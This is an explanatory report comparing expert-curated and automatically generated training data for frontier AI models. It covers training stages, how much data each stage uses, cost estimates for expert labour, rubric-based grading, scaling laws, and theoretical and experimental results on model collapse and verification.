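# Expert-curated versus automatically generated training data for frontier models

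## Who makes training data, and at which stage of training

Training data is the material an AI model learns from: web pages, books, computer code, worked answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and tasks that come with a way of scoring attempts. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, get it in two broad ways. For expert-curated data, they pay people with relevant professional or academic skill to choose, write or grade individual items. For automatically generated data, models and other software do this work, while people set up the process and spot-check the results. Data is also called synthetic if a model wrote or rewrote the content. A filter that picks good pages out of a web crawl is automatic too, but the pages are still human writing.

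Expert work is slow and training runs keep growing, so it is unclear whether experts can keep pace. Relying more on either expert-curated or automatically generated data also involves trade-offs in cost, data quality, capability or alignment (how far a model behaves as its makers and users intend). Both issues depend largely on the stage of training, because the stages differ enormously in how much data they use and what kind.

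### The stages of training

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Training runs in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Frontier companies publish little about the data used in each stage, so the best figures come from developers who release everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *K2-Horizon* (2026) does the same for a newer and larger family from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

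Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict each next token in a body of text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the K2-Horizon flagship on 15.1 trillion, and four smaller models in the same family on about 22 trillion. People wrote the web pages, code and scientific papers in these collections, mostly without model training in mind. Developers now also use large amounts of synthetic text, and the K2-Horizon team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining.

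Mid-training continues pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, with more mathematics, code and long documents. Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens at this stage, plus another 50 or 100 billion to prepare the model for long inputs. The flagship K2-Horizon model used 1.9 trillion tokens, including records of agents (models that use software tools) at work.

All later stages are post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering was trained on about 2.27 million such examples. Many of the prompts came from real users or older public collections, but other models wrote nearly all the reasoning and answers.

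Preference training uses pairs of answers, labelled to show which is better. In the original form of the method, a person reads both and picks one. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model without having people choose between the answers. They relied instead on the gap in ability between two models. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answers, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.

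Reinforcement learning (RL) needs tasks, each consisting of a prompt and a grader and often set in an environment where the model can act, such as a spreadsheet program or a code repository. The model makes several attempts at each task, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer has to supply only the prompts and graders, because the model writes the attempts itself. Olmo 3's reasoning model used only 104,869 prompts, but its attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. About 7% of the prompts came from a collection of college-level questions that subject experts had written for examinations.

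The order of training stages can vary, and the K2-Horizon flagship went through RL in five domains before SFT. The drop in data volume from pretraining to post-training is much more consistent. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens and all of its post-training at 45 billion, less than 1% as much. A page written carefully by an expert is a negligible part of a pretraining corpus, but it might matter a good deal in a set of 100,000 RL tasks, and hiring people to write a set of that size is at least conceivable. Post-training may not stay this small, though. SFT alone used 330 billion tokens for the K2-Horizon flagship, about seven times Olmo 3's whole post-training.

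### Making, designing and checking

Producing training data involves three separate jobs at every stage: making each item, designing the process, and verifying the results. Designing the process means choosing sources, deciding what instructions the writers get, and defining what counts as good. The verifier, which can be a person, a program or another model, accepts or rejects each item. People and models can each do some of all three jobs, so a developer can choose a different mix of the two for each job.

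| Stage | Making single items | Designing the process | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | People wrote most web text; models rewrite it or add to it | Engineers choose sources and proportions, guided by small trial runs | Software removes duplicates and poor pages; people read samples |
| Mid-training | People wrote the papers and code; models write reasoning and agent records | Engineers pick the skills to strengthen | Filters, plus benchmark scores from trial runs |
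| SFT | Experts, crowd workers or models write answers | Researchers choose prompts and writers, human or model | Reviewers, test programs or models |
| Preference training | People or models write and compare answers | People write guidelines or principles for the comparison | Second labellers or a model's scores |
| RL | Experts or models write prompts and rubrics | Experts map out real work; software can propose tasks that fit the files available | Experts redo the task; programs and models test it |

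Some datasets combine expert work with automatic generation. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, describes WorkForge, a system in which professionals write blueprints of how their work goes rather than finished tasks. A teacher, for instance, might set out how to compare pupils' answers with a model answer, group the errors and prepare explanations. Software then collects real files from the web to fit the blueprint, extracts facts from them, and generates tasks and graders around those facts. WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks across 40 professional domains. These tasks are automatically generated data by the definition above, since software made the individual items, but the pipeline still needs professionals to write the blueprints. An experiment in which synthetic items do as well as human ones therefore doesn't show whether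 the developer could have managed without experts.

In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, describes which data still comes from people. Models now write most SFT answers, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that models' preference labels are comparable to human ones, but frontier companies still guard human labels as a competitive advantage. People are still needed for benchmarks and their correct answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but have biases that a model trained on them can pick up.

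Human data also differs by who produces it. Crowd data comes from workers without special expertise, who can say which of two replies is friendlier or easier to follow. Expert data draws on knowledge the worker had before the job began. No common threshold separates the two. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of legal and financial problems, required a law degree for the legal part and, for finance, a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years of experience. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, required at least four years in the occupation, though its experts averaged 14, as well as a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Researchers often write only "human data", so a finding that synthetic data beats human data may be about crowd workers and not apply to experts such as tax lawyers.

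### One memo, made both ways

Companies keep their training tasks private, so most published detail about expert-made items comes from tests of models. Test items and training tasks have the same parts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments, and found that developers can use the same task for RL, for testing or for producing SFT examples.

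Suppose the item is a memo. A company plans to sell a subsidiary for cash, and its finance director asks what tax will follow.

For expert-curated data, a professional such as a tax lawyer writes the request, preferably from experience. Akyürek and colleagues asked their 182 professionals for questions that they or their clients would actually ask, and discouraged exam-style questions. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) went further in *APEX-Agents*. They had teams of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers act out whole client projects over five to ten days, with one person playing the customer. Each project produced an average of 166 files. The teams then wrote tasks that depend on those files, testing drafts on leading models to make the tasks harder.

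The lawyer then writes the ideal memo and a rubric, a list of criteria for grading other memos. A memo might earn 10 points for saying that the gain is taxable and 6 for explaining how to calculate it. It might lose 8 for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code, which covers tax-free distributions of a subsidiary's shares to the parent's shareholders and does not apply to a cash sale.

Other experts check the package. For PRBench, a second professional reviewed and edited each item, and independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they examined. Vidgen and colleagues had experts who had not seen the tasks do 96 of the 480 from scratch, which revealed a minor fault in the prompt, rubric or metadata of 10% of those 96. This is a harder test than reviewing a rubric, because a reader can approve every line without noticing that something is missing. Writing and checking packages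 takes time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) includes 83 packages from the data company Snorkel AI, each with a request, a rubric, source files and finished work. The median task would take an expert an estimated 4.0 hours to do, not counting the time spent writing and reviewing it.

The automatic route starts from a document, such as a guide to corporate sales found in a web crawl. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model first discards thin or boilerplate pages, labels the subject and proposes readers who might ask about it, such as a finance director or a student. A single model call then produces a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric. A different model checks that the question makes sense without the document, the answer is faithful to the document, and the rubric covers the main points. Of the items produced, 71.6% survived, leaving 101,847.

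During training, the model writes several memos in reply to the same question, and a language model acting as judge scores each one against every criterion. The reward for an answer $y$ to a question $q$ is

$$R(q,y)=\sum_k w_k\,J(q,y,c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight, and $J$ the judge's score between 0 and 1. With the lawyer's three criteria, a memo that gets everything right earns 16. One that omits the calculation earns 10, a complete memo that strays into Section 355 earns 8, and a memo with both faults earns 2. The average is 9, so training pushes the model towards the first two memos and away from the others. A developer who wants SFT examples can simply keep the best memo and discard the rest.

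(The expert route usually ends in the same machinery. A model did the grading for APEX-Agents, after matching experts' verdicts on 98.5% of 747 trial judgements.)

Pipelines filter generated questions differently. In *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026), a model answers each question a second time from the relevant passages alone, and the pipeline keeps the question-answer pair only if the two answers match. *The WoW* (2026), which covers a pipeline for educational documents, says such filters must ensure that harder questions have enough context to be clear but not so much that answering them only requires looking up the answer.

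The two memos may look alike, but their standards of correctness come from different places. ARES checks the answer against its source, so if the guide predates a change in the law, an answer that matches the guide passes even though it is wrong. A competent tax lawyer should notice the error, and may also know what clients in this position forget to ask, which perhaps no document records. There is some evidence that this knowledge matters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones raised the accuracy of model judges by about 27%. But expert-written sets are much smaller than ARES, which contains 1.1 million criteria. Legal experts wrote 12,337 for *LexRubric* (2026), a set of Chinese legal tasks that each went through three independent rounds of annotation, and 182 professionals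 wrote 19,356 for PRBench.

### From paid labellers to professionals

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it paid labellers to write and rank answers. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public in November 2022 (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*, 2026). People were then the only source of good enough answers and labels, Lambert writes, but that changed within a year or two. In 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model applies them to criticise and compare answers. Stanford's Alpaca followed in 2023 with 52,000 instruction-following examples. Models of GPT-4's generation could both write and judge answers, which left much less need for ordinary crowd work. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, then showed how much a model could gain from RL on mathematics and coding problems that software can grade. Demand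 for RL tasks has since spread to office work, such as expense reports and spreadsheets, where somebody has to know what a good result looks like. Companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, now sell RL environments too, according to Barber and Denain. One founder told them that these companies mainly contribute people, because they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire.

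### What kinds of evidence there are

No single study compares the two routes at the scale of a frontier model and across all the stages. The evidence comes in pieces:

- Arithmetic puts a ceiling on how much experts can write, and theory works out when repeated training on model output leads to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy. Both are only as good as their assumptions.
- Controlled experiments train the same model on different data and compare the results. They are the best evidence about cause and effect, though most use models far smaller than the frontier.
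- Interviews give a view of practice inside companies that publish little. Some of the people interviewed sell the product under discussion.
- Audits count the errors in finished datasets, which need not tell anyone how much harm those errors do in training.
- Developers' disclosures and spending show what they choose when their own money is at stake, usually without the reasons.

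## How much data expert labour can supply

Experts write far too slowly to supply the text needed for pretraining. Their speed is roughly fixed while larger models need more text, so expert-curated data falls further behind with each generation of models. This is the simplest argument against relying on experts, but developers mostly use them in the later stages of training, where the need for data depends much less on model size.

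### Twenty tokens per parameter

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. A developer can spend it on a larger model, meaning one with more parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns), or on training a smaller model with more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

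$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $E$ the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are fitted constants. Training takes about $6ND$ floating-point operations (FLOP), so a fixed budget fixes the product of $N$ and $D$ and leaves only the balance between them to choose. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, as they nearly are in practice, the loss is lowest when

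$$\frac{D}{N}=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters does not depend on the compute budget, so it is the same for small and large models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.35 and a $B$ about 2.85 times $A$, which produce the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

Under this rule, a developer who doubles the parameters must also double the text, which quadruples the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same computation on much less text. Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

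Developers now train well past the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the cost of training but does not account for the cost of running the model, and a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

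Most large models are now mixtures of experts, in which the "experts" are blocks of the network (not people) and only a few blocks process each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for each token. A table from Epoch AI lists it at 22 training tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter, and Kimi K2, from July 2025, at 15.5 and 484. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, estimates typical practice at 36 and 614, and cites studies in which data needs follow total parameters. If those studies are right, developers are still within a factor of two of the 2022 rule. If data needs follow active parameters instead, developers are at thirty times the rule, which then greatly understates how much text they will use to train a model of a given size.

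### One year of expert writing

The data company Mercor claims to have more than 30,000 experts, paid an average of $95 an hour, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, Briefly's summary of a Big Think article. We can estimate how much they could write by assuming that each expert works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks and writes 1,000 finished tokens (about 750 words) an hour, including the time to think, look things up and revise. Together, 30,000 experts would work 30 million hours and write 30 billion tokens, for $2.85 billion in wages. Their output would be 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 30 trillion tokens, which is about twice the size of the K2-Horizon flagship's.

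If the same people made RL tasks instead, at eight hours per task, they would finish 3.75 million. The table shows the results under different assumptions. Its columns for tokens and tasks are alternatives, because each assumes that all the hours go to that one kind of work.

| Assumption | Hours | Tokens | Share of 30 trillion | Eight-hour tasks | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 million | 30 billion | 0.1% | 3.75 million | $2.85 billion |
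| Non-stop typing at 30 words a minute | 30 million | 72 billion | 0.24% | 3.75 million | $2.85 billion |
| Only the hours that $500 million buys | 5.3 million | 5.3 billion | 0.02% | 660,000 | $0.5 billion |
| One million experts, 40 hours a week | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 6.7% | 250 million | $190 billion |

The $500 million row gives a realistic comparison because it uses Mercor's annual revenue rate, reported in the same article. If all of that revenue had gone on wages, each expert would have averaged about three and a half hours a week. The base case therefore describes the output of several companies the size of Mercor. Even the row with the most generous assumptions leaves 93% of the corpus unwritten, and writing all of it at the base-case speed would take 30 billion hours and cost $2.85 trillion.

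One reply is that expert tokens are better than web tokens, so a model needs fewer of them. There is something to this. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original analysis, cites work in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter. But the gap to close is enormous. By the 20-token rule, 30 billion tokens suit a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2 in 2019. Training on the same text several times helps a bit, though Tramel puts the useful limit at about four passes for conventional models and two for mixtures of experts. For 30 billion expert tokens to replace the 20 trillion that the rule prescribes for a trillion-parameter model, each one would have to be worth nearly 700 ordinary ones. (Small, carefully chosen sets do better in fine-tuning, where the model already has most of what it needs.)

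Automatic generation has no such limit. At the base-case rate, a billion expert tokens cost $95 million. Tramel estimates that a small model can rephrase web pages for between $14 and $35 per billion tokens on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and for less than $4 on newer ones. These are rough estimates, and rephrasing a page doesn't add knowledge the way a good expert can. Still, expert text costs several million times as much, so generated text can be worth using even if each token is much less useful.

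### The text people have already written

Developers have been able to ignore these costs because people had already written the text, mostly for other reasons and without charging AI companies. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write equally large training sets from scratch for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers type 30 words a minute, with virtually no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

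Even so, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training for every model. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, probably partly because DeepSeek-V3's training was cheap. Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of writing one training set with the annual revenue of ten organisations. It would have exceeded 10% of revenue for eight of them, including three for which it would have exceeded the whole year's revenue.

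Kandpal and Raffel argue that the original writers deserve payment, and they count every word alike, whoever wrote it. Their estimate of about $2 per thousand words is therefore a floor for expert writing, compared with $127 in the Mercor example. They also report that the fifteenth edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, written by experts, cost $32 million excluding printing for about 40 million words, or $800 per thousand words before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, $2.85 billion buys fewer than 5 billion tokens, so the assumption that an expert finishes a thousand tokens an hour was optimistic.

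The free supply is finite, however. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public human text exists. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text per page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They then removed poor pages, keeping between 10% and 40% of the deduplicated text, and allowed for training on the rest several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens at the time and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would use up the stock in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Training on five times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters would bring the date forward to 2027.

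In 2022, Epoch AI first forecast that good text would run out by 2024. It later moved the date, partly because new experiments showed that models could reuse text, and partly because carefully filtered web pages had outperformed collections such as books and scientific papers. The second reason is evidence against a large advantage for curated text in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, still puts the stock of text between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and says it could run out before 2030 on current trends. But Epoch AI doesn't expect this to stop training from growing, because developers can turn to synthetic data, images and video.

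Villalobos and colleagues dismiss the idea of hiring writers in a footnote. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day of the year, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that internet users uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. At that rate, internet users take about half an hour to an hour and a half to upload as much text as the 30,000 experts produce in a year. If corpora kept growing 2.4-fold a year, keeping the experts' share at 0.1% would require 2.4 million experts after five years.

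### How fast models are growing

That last calculation assumes that the growth continues, which there are reasons to doubt. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024, Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion a year later, and the K2-Horizon flagship on 15.1 trillion in 2026. Other models, including the smaller K2-Horizon models, used more, and the largest developers don't publish their figures. But disclosed corpora are well below the 58 trillion tokens that the old trend implies for 2026.

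Model size is harder to observe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), who discussed the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes post-training. The Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude and better algorithms account for much of the recent progress.

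Training compute limits a model's size but doesn't determine it. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{26}$ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 0.9 trillion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, thinks 60 tokens per parameter is more likely, which would mean about 530 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the models that Chinchilla beat in 2022, also had 530 billion parameters. So at either ratio, most of these Claude models have less than twice as many active parameters as the largest models of 2022, though their total parameter counts could be several times higher. Outsiders know these numbers only roughly. Nesov's guess for one series of Claude models fell from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion after the disclosure.

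The largest models may be an exception. Training computation for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and the highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about $9.4\times10^{26}$ FLOP. About half of notable models have no estimate, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the least certain estimates a margin of error of a factor of 31 in either direction. Kaplan's disclosure covers most but not all Claude models, so Anthropic's largest could also be well above the others. But under the 20-token rule, 4.3-fold annual growth in computation implies only about twice as many tokens each year, because the number of parameters grows too.

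More importantly, the rule is about pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training computation when European legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since added a lot of reasoning training, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and synthetic data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, but that doesn't prove they caused it.

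No known law ties the number of RL tasks to the number of parameters. A task is useful only while the model can still learn from it. Once every tax memo earns the full 16 points, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing more from the task. The developer then needs a harder one, whether or not the new model is larger. As models become more capable, they therefore use up the easy tasks, and the replacements tend to be longer and more difficult to write and grade.

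### Tokens, tasks and judgements

The question of whether experts can keep pace therefore conflates three different demands. Experts can't supply the pretraining corpus, though they can add a few billion tokens of something the web lacks, and this may well be worth doing. They can supply a larger share of the data used after pretraining. The same 30 billion tokens equal about two thirds of Olmo 3's entire post-training data, or 9% of what the K2-Horizon flagship used for SFT alone.

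Experts could feasibly supply enough tasks, since the model writes the attempts itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and led to trillions of generated tokens. At the base-case speed, experts would need 50,000 hours to write fifty million tokens, which would cost less than $5 million. The 3.75 million tasks in the example are 36 times as many as the prompts in Olmo 3's reasoning RL. With the same total hours, experts could spend 286 hours on each task and still match Olmo 3's number.

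How long that margin lasts depends on how quickly tasks become harder. If the hours per task double five times, from eight to 256, the same workforce makes about 117,000 tasks a year, or half that if only half pass checking. Such an increase is plausible, given the days of role-play behind each APEX-Agents project. Frontier developers probably also want more tasks than the makers of Olmo 3 did. Epoch AI expects hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable, along with data on subjects where models' knowledge is poor, though it admits that there is little evidence for this.

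Experts have enough hours to supply preference labels, but not to grade every attempt in RL. In 30 million hours, they could make 120 million comparisons at 15 minutes each, 600 times as many as Olmo 3's preference set contains. Reading a trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take 50 million hours, which is more than the whole workforce has in a year, and DeepSeek R1's training produced trillions of tokens. Experts therefore have to write the rubric or test, let a model or program apply it, and check a sample. Reading 1% of a trillion tokens would take 500,000 hours and cost about $48 million.

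People who can judge the work are scarcer than hours. As models improve, fewer people can tell good work from bad on the hardest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Suppose only one in a hundred of the 30,000 experts can reliably judge a model's best work, and each verdict takes eight hours. Those 300 people could give 37,500 verdicts a year. Higher pay might attract some more of them, but training new ones takes years.

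The shortage is less serious where software can check the result. A programmer who writes a good set of tests doesn't need to read every attempt, and may not need to be a better programmer than the model. No such test exists for the tax memo, so its grader must be at least as good at tax law as the model or have time to look up every claim. If the person who writes the rubric misses a problem, every attempt will be graded without checking for it.

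## What theory says about training on model-generated data

Experts write too slowly to fill a pretraining corpus, so developers who run short of human text will have models generate more. Theory gives some idea of when this can work. A model trained only on an earlier model's unchecked output gradually loses information that the process can't restore. Results can be much better if training also draws on outside information, such as fresh human text or a verifier that rejects wrong answers. Researchers disagree mainly about how much outside information is enough and how fast models deteriorate without it.

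### The simplest collapse

Take a very simple "model", a normal distribution (the bell curve), which has only a mean and a variance. A researcher fits it to $n$ real measurements, draws $n$ new numbers from the fit, fits a second normal distribution to those numbers alone, and repeats. The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean $\bar x$. The result is slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean $\mu$:

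$$\sum_{i}(x_i-\mu)^2=\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2+n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

If the true variance is $\sigma^2$, the left side averages $n\sigma^2$. The last term averages $\sigma^2$, because the mean of $n$ numbers has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the middle term, and dividing by $n$ gives an expected fitted variance of $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$. Every round repeats the loss, so after $t$ rounds

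$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 numbers per round, 1% of the variance goes each time, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians often divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$ to correct the bias, which keeps the expected variance constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance of any single chain still goes to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to $n$. Chance pushes the variance up or down in each round, and a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves a 1% loss. A few chains with high variance keep the average constant while the variance of the typical chain shrinks. With 100 numbers per round, the median chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 rounds, even with the correction. *A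 Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single chains matter more than the average, because a developer trains one series of models and can't average over many.

In language, rare items go first. If a model merely copied word frequencies, a word that occurred once in a million-word corpus would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the next million words, and would then be gone for good. Suresh and colleagues calculate that a word with $\lambda$ occurrences survives $k$ rounds with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. Over 100 rounds, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance, while one that occurred once has at most about 3%. (Real language models give some probability to almost any word, so they forget less abruptly.)

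*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought model collapse to wide attention. The paper defines it as a degenerative process in which data generated by one generation of models pollute the training set of the next. Models first lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution, and later converge on a distribution unlike the original, often with much less variety.

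To test this, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue each 64-token block of the training text, fine-tuned the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose again in later generations, though these models kept some of what the first had learned. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

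The theory in the *Nature* paper assumes that each generation trains only on data from the one before, and Shumailov and colleagues also discarded the original articles in this experiment. In another version, they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation's training set. Performance fell only slightly, although the models in that version also trained for twice as long.

### Replacing data or adding to it

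Developers don't usually throw away their human text when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two approaches, one that replaces the old data in each round and one that adds the new data to it.

Their mathematical version uses linear regression, which predicts a number from $d$ inputs. The first model learns from $T$ real examples and has an expected error of $c=\sigma^2d/(T-d-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. Each model then produces $T$ new labels, with fresh noise, for the next model to learn from. If each batch replaces the last, the noise from every round adds up in full, and the error after $n$ rounds is $cn$. If the developer keeps all the batches, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its noise shifts the fit by $1/i$ as much, which contributes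 $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error:

$$E_n=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c\approx1.64\,c$$

The infinite sum of $1/i^2$ is $\pi^2/6$, so the error never exceeds that limit. In an intermediate case, the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time. The noise from round $i$ then contributes $1/i$, and the total grows slowly but without limit.

| Training data in each round | Error after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
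|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch, always the same size | $10c$ | $100c$ | None |
| Newest synthetic batch, growing in proportion to the round number | $2.9c$ | $5.2c$ | None |
| All real and synthetic data so far | $1.55c$ | $1.63c$ | $1.64c$ |

This bound limits how much harm generated data can do, but the error never falls below $c$, which the first model achieved with real data alone. In this setting, a developer would therefore do best not to generate any training data.

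Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained series of language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. Error rose when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. The original stories were synthetic too, generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under replacement, models deteriorated faster if the sampling settings made their output more predictable. This may have contributed to the *Nature* result, because Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which favours likely continuations. In models that generated images of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the images lost details such as glasses.

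*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions, citing a 2025 proof by Barzilai and Shamir. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This doesn't contradict the $\pi^2/6$ result, which is about whether the error grows from round to round. The 0.1% proof is about whether extra data keeps reducing the error. Researchers call both kinds of failure "collapse".

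### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. They sorted these into three families: error on real data rises, the distribution loses its original shape, or additional data helps less than it should. Applying different definitions to the same experiment can lead to opposite conclusions. When one team trained an image generator on pictures of faces it had generated, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. That team counted any increase as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that the model had not collapsed.

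Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error under the conditions they consider realistic, where human text is kept and datasets grow and improve. They do expect models to lose rare data, but they can't tell how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation experiments, so this assessment isn't neutral, but the distinction between a catastrophic rise in error and the loss of rare data is useful.

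In a model that only copies word frequencies, the number of training rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset, so developers could train trillions of models first. Rare words can disappear much sooner, because their survival depends on how often they occur, regardless of the size of the corpus. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs five times has about a 42% chance of vanishing within ten rounds. The more plausible danger for pretraining on the web is therefore that models forget obscure facts and unusual styles long before anyone sees a general decline. Lambert associates collapse in practice mostly with repetitive, unfiltered output from a single model, and thinks that human data, varied teacher models and strict filtering largely prevent it.

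### What a verifier adds

None of these results involves checking the generated data. Suppose a model writes tax memos and gets 60% of them right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right memos and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 memos, it accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones. A student model trained on the accepted memos therefore learns from a set that is about 87% right, compared with 60% for the generator's unfiltered output.

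The improvement comes from the verifier's ability to distinguish right memos from wrong ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a memo is right by $0.9/0.2=4.5$, from 1.5 to 1 up to 6.75 to 1. A second verifier of the same quality would raise the share of correct memos to 97% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but a second copy of the same verifier would add nothing because it would make the same mistakes.

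The next table shows what happens as the verifier lets more wrong memos through.

| Wrong memos accepted | Yield | Share of accepted memos that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 20% | 62% | 87% |
| 40% | 70% | 77% |
| 60% | 78% | 69% |
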